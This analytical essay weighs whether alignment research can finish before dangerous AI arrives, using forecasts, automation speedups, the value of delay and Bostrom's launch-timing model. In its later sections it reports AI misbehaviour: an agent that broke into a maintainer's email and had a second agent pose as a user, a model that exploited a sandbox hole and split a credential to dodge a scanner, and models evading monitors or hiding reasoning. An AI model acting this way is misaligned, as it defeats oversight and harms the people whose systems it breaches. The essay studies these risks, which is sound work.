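In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

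AI may have contributed even though the rate held steady. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress might have slowed without AI's help. But the result would be surprising if tenfold faster coding produced tenfold faster research.

A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. He called AI's help in building its successors a significant factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). Something may have changed between October and the end of November, but the two statements are also about different things. AI can be important to a lab's work without making its progress faster than before, and a lab can release models more often without improving them more each year. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, so the October report is better evidence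 about speed.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports an informal poll from late 2025 in which managers of Anthropic's alignment teams said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If 75% to 90% of a team can do as much with the tools as the full team could without them, the tools make each person about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. This estimate is rough because it rests on managers' guesses, and the tools have improved a great deal since the poll.

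When AI speeds up the early stages of research, later stages such as testing and checking can become the bottleneck. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty in alignment to shift in this way, from proposing ideas to designing tests that agents can't game. A team that gets a hundred promising methods in a weekend may take months to find out which work.

### The case for handing over the research

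Leike is optimistic largely because of what happened in 2025. Early that year, models trained heavily with reinforcement learning lied and cheated often enough that he wrote an internal memo about his worries. By November, Anthropic's newest models did much better in automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Fairly simple changes to the training data had nearly eliminated one serious group of failures, including blackmail.

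Over the same year, Claude took over most of the coding on Leike's team and much of the reading of transcripts. It had also passed the brainstorming part of the team's job interview. Leike therefore expects that small improvements to existing models will produce an automated researcher. If its research taste is poor, he suggests letting it try many ideas, then repeating the experiments that gave interesting results until people trust those results.

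AI researchers could shorten the work a great deal. The blog Astral Codex Ten says Leike hopes to put thousands of effective researcher-years into the problem within a few months. Fitting three thousand researcher-years into three months would take 12,000 copies working at human speed, or 1,200 working ten times as fast. The blog calls this the best hope, but says it assumes that today's alignment goes deeper than surface behaviour and that AI will pass through a stage when it is simple enough to align fully and clever enough to help with superintelligence.

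### Work that nobody can grade

The main objection is that people can't safely delegate work they can't grade to systems they can't yet trust. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that doing so could end in disaster even if no AI attempts sabotage, because a convincing safety assessment could contain a mistake that nobody notices.

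An AI's research mistakes could be harder to find than a human researcher's. Training an AI on people's approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would, such as putting a secret test for scheming in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model tend to miss the same mistakes, so they are bad at correcting each other.

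Shared blind spots can make reassuring papers much weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of scheming, and agents write ten papers about it. Each paper is certain to be reassuring if the model is honest and has a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is scheming. If all ten are reassuring and their errors are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to 0.1%. Now suppose all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, they would all be reassuring even if the model were scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%. A reader who treated the papers as independent would underestimate the risk almost a hundredfold, even if every paper reported its own results correctly.

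Alignment researchers, unlike most scientists, may not be able to count on later experiments to expose such mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* therefore concludes that agents must do well on work that is hard to judge before anyone relies on them for it. In January 2026 Leike admitted that his team had made little progress on training for such work, despite focusing on it for much of 2025.

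One reply is that people will keep checking the important results for some time, even as AI does more of the research, and can correct errors they see repeatedly. These checks should catch many errors in experiments, but they help less in judging whether an experiment's results apply to a much more capable model.

Carlsmith writes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people usually evaluate research both by examining the result and by asking whether they trust the process that produced it. A manager who reviews an employee's code may catch honest mistakes but miss a bug the employee hid on purpose, so the review is only reassuring if the manager has reason to trust the employee. People have less evidence that they can trust an AI, so they need to be better at examining its results.

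How much AI researchers can shorten the work depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about work where a score measures progress, and about ordinary experiments, which people have a good record of judging. He worries most about conceptual research, such as developing threat models or making the case that a system is safe. People can evaluate this research only by thinking and arguing about it, and philosophers have argued over some questions for centuries without agreeing. He expects the path to superintelligence to require at least some conceptual research.

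He proposes automating the experiments first and using them to find better ways of judging everything else. For example, researchers could take a recent result in string theory that a model has never seen and ask physicists from other fields to reach it with the model's help. They could then compare the physicists' answer with the published one. If a way of supervising the model works on many such problems, people have some reason to trust it on problems without a known answer.

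One commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong doubted that this would be enough. If a model identifies an important idea missing from an analysis, people can usually check the idea, but if it finds no gaps, they have nothing to check. Carlsmith replied that capability researchers have the same difficulty, because they can't tell whether a model has failed to suggest a better design. That is true, but a missed design only makes training less efficient, while a missed flaw in a safety argument could be fatal.

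All of this becomes harder if the AI is scheming. It could deliberately do poor work or hide good ideas and still pass checks designed to catch honest mistakes. Carlsmith thinks people might still get useful experimental work from such a system under strict controls, but he considers this a dangerous last resort.

Leike seems right about a large part of the work. The 2026 experiments show that agents can already search for methods faster and more cheaply than people when a reliable score exists, and that people can check what the agents find. The objection is stronger for the judgements that come before and after the search, because neither experiment tested them. If those judgements take people 15 years, even perfectly automating the experiments won't bring the total below 15 years.

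### Faster alignment, faster capabilities

The same tools also speed up the development of more capable AI, so what matters is the ratio between the two speedups. Suppose alignment needs ten more years at today's pace and dangerous AI is eight years away. The table shows what happens if AI speeds up each kind of research by a different amount:

| Alignment speedup | Capability speedup | Years to solve alignment | Years to dangerous AI |
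|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 | 8 |
| 5 times | 5 times | 2 | 1.6 |
| 2.7 times | 5 times | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 5 times | 2.7 times | 2 | 3.0 |

In this example, if AI speeds up alignment and capabilities research equally, alignment still finishes late, but by less than five months instead of two years. To finish in time, alignment needs a speedup at least 1.25 times as large as the one for capabilities. Anything that doesn't speed up, such as the time governments need to react, also takes up a larger share of the time available.

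Capability research will probably gain more from automation than alignment research will, because its results are easier to measure, so agents can train and test themselves against a score. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that capability research might be easier to automate however hard people work on automating alignment, and Carlsmith called this "very possible". Chen and colleagues also worry that automated alignment research could slow down. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train, but some failures may appear only when a model works for days, and testing fixes for those would take far longer.

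Alignment has some advantages too. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capability research, so a shortage of chips might slow alignment less. Companies can also choose to assign more of their agents to alignment, so the ratio depends partly on their decisions, but competition gives them a reason to put most of their agents on capabilities.

Some of their leaders want help in changing that. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a 2026 statement whose signatories include the chief executive of Anthropic and chief scientists and co-founders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Carlsmith also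 thinks extra time would still be extremely valuable once people had automated alignment research, because doing all that research in a hurry while AI was rapidly improving itself would be very dangerous.

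## Is the research on course to finish in time?

A forecaster can judge whether alignment research will finish in time by estimating how much of the work is done, projecting how fast the rest will go, and comparing the finish date with an AI timeline. Dearnaley did this in early 2026 and concluded that the field will very likely be late. His conclusion depends on only a few numbers, so it is easy to see how changing them would affect it.

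### From the share done to a finish date

Dearnaley's gut feeling is that the field is 10% to 20% done, and McAleese's count of researchers suggests that the field grows by about 20% a year. At that rate, it would be 2.5 times as large in five years (1.2^5 ≈ 2.5). If it has always grown at that rate, the total work it has done would also be 2.5 times as large. The field would then be 25% to 50% done.

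Dearnaley wants the field's growth to rise to 50% a year. Yearly effort would then be 7.6 times as large after five years, but the total work done would be only about four times as large, because most of the new researchers would have had little time to contribute. The work would be 40% or 80% done. He hopes AGI is at least five years away and wants researchers to know how to control superintelligence by then, so even this faster growth would not be enough.

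He stops at five years, but the same assumptions also give finish dates. With steady growth of 20%:

years left = ln(1 ÷ share done) ÷ ln(1.2)

The table gives results calculated this way, with two shares outside his range for comparison. In the last column, growth is 20% until now and 50% from now on.

| Share done today | Years left at 20% growth | Years left at 50% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.3 | 13.3 |
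| 10% | 12.6 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| 40% | 5.0 | 3.6 |

If alignment research was 10% done in early 2026, it would finish in late 2038 at the current growth rate. If it was 20% done, it would finish around the end of 2034. Faster growth would move those dates up to 2033 and late 2031.

The share of the work already done matters most, because it is the least certain number. At 20% growth, halving the share adds 3.8 years. If the true share is 1% rather than 10%, the finish moves back by 12.6 years, while raising growth to 50% brings it forward by only about five years. Growth would matter more if it stopped, because a field that stayed at its present size would need another 49 years to do the remaining 90%. The number of researcher-years so far doesn't affect the date, because the formula uses only the share.

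All these dates are too early if the remaining work includes a long chain of steps that must be done in order. For example, the field can't finish in 5.7 years if eight years of such steps remain. AI labour would bring the dates forward. If AI doubled everyone's output from now on, a field that is 10% done would finish in 9.4 years instead of 12.6, and with a tenfold increase it would finish in 3.5. But these figures assume that AI speeds up all of the work by that much, and so far AI agents have mainly proved capable on tasks where a score measures success.

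### When could dangerous AI arrive?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the most distant dates among recent forecasts. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, said 2047. The experts' figures imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25), so alignment research that finished in late 2038 would probably be in time.

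The panel's date is probably later than the real deadline, though. Its definition requires a product on sale that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI could be dangerous without meeting that standard in every occupation, and the company that built it might never sell it.

The panel also seems to have underestimated short-term progress. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert on the panel expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

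With Ord's median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world, the same field would have about an even chance of finishing in time. Other forecasts have shifted. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* shows that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their AGI forecasts to later dates during 2025 and then to earlier ones in 2026. Their group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier again.

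Christiano expects much less time. He was the more hopeful of the two in his 2022 exchange with Alfour, but in November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), by "takeover" he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals, and someone trying to stop them would have as little effect as someone trying to stop the US military.

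In an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said he sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year at around 10%, and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he puts the risk near 50% over three years if the companies fail to act. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

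The one in three chance of superintelligence is a timeline estimate, but the takeover figures also depend on how hard he thinks alignment is and on what companies do. If superintelligence arrives that soon, even the fastest finish in Dearnaley's range, 5.7 years, would be far too late.

The companies' own figures fit a short timeline better than a long one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) collected some of them in a letter to the prime minister, which the government published on 29 November. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) summarises the letter:

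- OpenAI says that for each day its researchers work, they direct almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents, up from half a day at the start of the year. The agents finish nearly half of the research tasks that take several hours without human help.
- Anthropic says that AI leads 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.
- METR estimates from internal company data that models are improving about twice as fast as before.

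METR doesn't sell AI, so it has less to gain from impressive figures about it than companies that do. Its estimate is hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's October report of no significant speedup, unless the speedup is recent or some companies have gained more than others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written of a "country of geniuses in a data center". Haggstrom reports in *Full speed ahead!* that Amodei thought it might arrive as soon as late 2026 or perhaps a few years later.

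If models do improve twice as fast, AI that was six years away is now three years away. On Dearnaley's estimates, the research is on course to finish late if Christiano or the companies are roughly right about timing, but has a good chance of finishing in time if the panel is right. If the field is only 1% done, it would finish around 2051 at the current growth rate, which is later than even the panel's median estimate.

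### Good news

Some researchers think much less work remains than it once seemed. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, assuming no further progress on alignment. He is more optimistic partly because current models are better aligned than he expected.

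Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at Redwood Research and FAR.AI, left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because no new model will suddenly be powerful enough to defeat everyone. Training a model is expensive, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress from one model to the next has been smooth.

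Anthropic's newer models have also done better in automated audits, and Greenblatt says basic methods of using AI to supervise AI have worked better than he expected.

Dalrymple's new estimate mostly reflects a belief that the problem is easier than he thought, which raises the share of the work that is done without anyone having done more research. The estimate also leaves a one in twenty chance of extinction even at the low end. According to Transformer, Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, said in December 2025 that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. The field could therefore be nearly finished by Dalrymple's standard and still be very far from finished by Russell's.

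Garriga-Alonso's argument depends on progress staying smooth. If AI really has begun to double the speed of its own development, the past few years are a less reliable guide to the next few.

### Bad news

Reuters reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This is partly good news, since the tests found a problem and the company acted on it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But on 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop.

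Overseeing models is also getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that recent models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning and have more control over what their written reasoning shows. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some properties monitors rely on are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

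Christiano gave his Toronto audience an example from an AISI evaluation earlier in the year. A Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete its task. When a human maintainer got in the way, it created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

These findings reveal a weakness in the projection, which assumes that progress is never lost. Suppose that monitoring models' written reasoning accounts for two of the ten percentage points in Dearnaley's estimate, and that this monitoring stops working. The field would then be 8% done and, at the current growth rate, would finish 1.2 years later than projected.

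### Why today's tests may not show the distance left

If the field is 10% done and grows by 20% a year, it should be 12% done next year. No existing test could distinguish 10% from 12%, partly because tests cover only the failures that someone thought of.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes misbehavior that the company's tests missed. It involved a model that works alone for very long periods, the same one that disproved the unit distance conjecture. During limited internal use, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, but the rules of the benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub. It spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, found one, and posted the results on GitHub. Another time, a scanner blocked it for using an access credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them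 while the program ran.

Earlier models had given up when they reached such barriers, so a test on those models would have made the barriers look adequate. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious attempts to get around the new safeguards. OpenAI treats this as a success for releasing models in stages, which seems fair for failures people can survive. But the episode also means that the next increase in ability may bring failures the current tests don't cover.

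Greenblatt, like Leike and Hubinger, expects the hardest problems to come once models are much more capable than people, when "lots of stuff starts breaking down". Amodei also expects trouble around when AI systems become more powerful than humans, because they will have many more ways to act, including ways to hide what they are doing.

Bad results on today's models can therefore be stronger evidence about the difficulty of alignment than good ones. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that current models would pass a set of tests 95% of the time if it is easy and 80% of the time if it is hard, since even in the hard case the worst problems come later. A pass raises the chance that alignment is easy from 50% to only 54%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. These numbers are invented, but a failure shifts the estimate more than a pass whenever a pass is likely in both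 cases.

### How much is a year of delay worth?

If the research may finish late, people can try to delay the AI. How much one extra year helps depends on how much work people think is left. The table assumes that, without a delay, AI that must be aligned would arrive in three years. The first two rows use made-up ranges. The last row uses Cotton-Barratt's model, with 10,000 researcher-years of work so far, an upper limit of 1,000,000 and growth of 20% a year.

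| Belief about the remaining work | What one extra year adds to the chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|
| Two to six years, all equally likely | 25 percentage points |
| 10 to 50 years, all equally likely | Nothing, unless the total delay is longer than seven years |
| Unknown even to within a factor of ten | About 4 percentage points |

A one-year pause is therefore worth most to people who think alignment is nearly solved. Someone who expects alignment to take decades should want a much longer pause, or value a short one mainly as a step towards it. In the second row, each year after the seventh adds 2.5 percentage points.

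In the last row, a year of delay adds about the same amount to the chance of finishing in time whenever the deadline falls, because each year of 20% growth covers the same fraction of a doubling and each doubling has the same chance of containing the solution. With an upper limit of 10,000,000 researcher-years, a year adds 2.6 percentage points instead of 4. All these figures assume that people keep doing useful research during the delay, which is less likely if they have no stronger models to study.

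### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Delay also has drawbacks, and in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate when they outweigh the benefits. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure ageing and most diseases. He counts only the interests of people alive now.

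He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. If they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching at once therefore increases life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below 97%. If success would give people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit falls to 33%.

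People can also wait while researchers make the AI safer. In the model, everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying in each year of waiting, and the risk from launching falls by a fixed percentage a year. Waiting makes sense until the gain in safety no longer makes up for the deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best waiting times:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
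|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In this model, the best wait can be short when safety research is fast, because the risk soon becomes small. It can also be short when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Launching is then the best choice even at a 50% risk of killing everyone. Someone who believes that alignment needs a century of work could therefore use the model to argue against any delay.

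Bostrom then lets the speed of safety research vary. He expects it to be moderate before AGI exists and very fast just afterwards, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After that, it falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, before progress slows again. If the risk today is 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives. At these rates, the five years before AGI cut the risk by 23%, and the pause cuts what remains by 48%.

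If people could also choose how fast to reach AGI, their best option in the model would be to skip those five years and take the pause sooner. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. The tests can separate terrible systems from the rest but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. When nobody knows the initial risk in that scenario, the tests raise the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. People should then use the test results to decide when to launch, instead of fixing a date.

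### Objections to the model

The most common objection is that the model leaves out future generations. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the model's moral view the whole truth, but that it is worth working out what each part of a complicated morality implies. He pointed out that governments also spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations.

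The choice makes an enormous difference. Suppose that people care only about whether humanity survives, and that waiting costs a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes. With a 50% risk from AI today, the same kind of calculation gives these waits:

- 170 years if the risk falls by 1% a year, where Bostrom's model says to launch now
- 38 years if it falls by 10% a year, instead of 9.4
- 8 years if it falls by 50% a year, instead of 3.9

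Another model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher one.

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom also ignores what living people want. He thinks most would refuse to accept even a small chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, and that many care about people not yet born. He argues that nobody should take such a risk without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and that the paper doesn't mention consent. Bostrom can answer that analysing a choice doesn't settle who should make it, just as a surgeon can explain the odds and leave the decision to the patient. But no company has asked the public for its consent.

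The model also seems to overstate how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's 8.2 billion people. If the risk falls by 10% a year, then at the actual death rate it is best to launch only once the risk is down to about 6%, compared with 19% in the model. The difference shrinks over longer delays, because the people alive today grow older and die at a higher rate.

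Some of the recommendations change completely with small changes in what people value. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the basic model's recommendation is to launch now. If people value each future year of life 3% less than the one before, the recommendation is to wait 29 years. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good as life today, the recommendation is again to launch now.

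### Pause now or later?

Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause depends on the burst of safety progress after AGI and on developers being able to stop once they have AGI. Soares would doubt that the burst could replace long research steps that must be done one after another. Christiano doubts that stopping will be easy, because he thinks AI companies can't yet protect their models and research secrets from theft. If a company built a superintelligence and held it back for safety reasons, China might steal it, so the company would feel unable to slow down even if its models were going wrong. He therefore wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms now, until they can keep those algorithms secure.

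Bostrom agrees that a pause can go wrong, but several of his examples are about pausing too early. People might decide the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to less careful developers or to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends.

Both also hope that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence while rapidly improving. Christiano told Patel that this is the hope, and that no current approach has better than even odds of working. A pause after AGI would give AI systems time to find a solution, but only if the companies can keep their models secure throughout the pause. If they can't, a year of delay before AGI may be the only kind of delay available.
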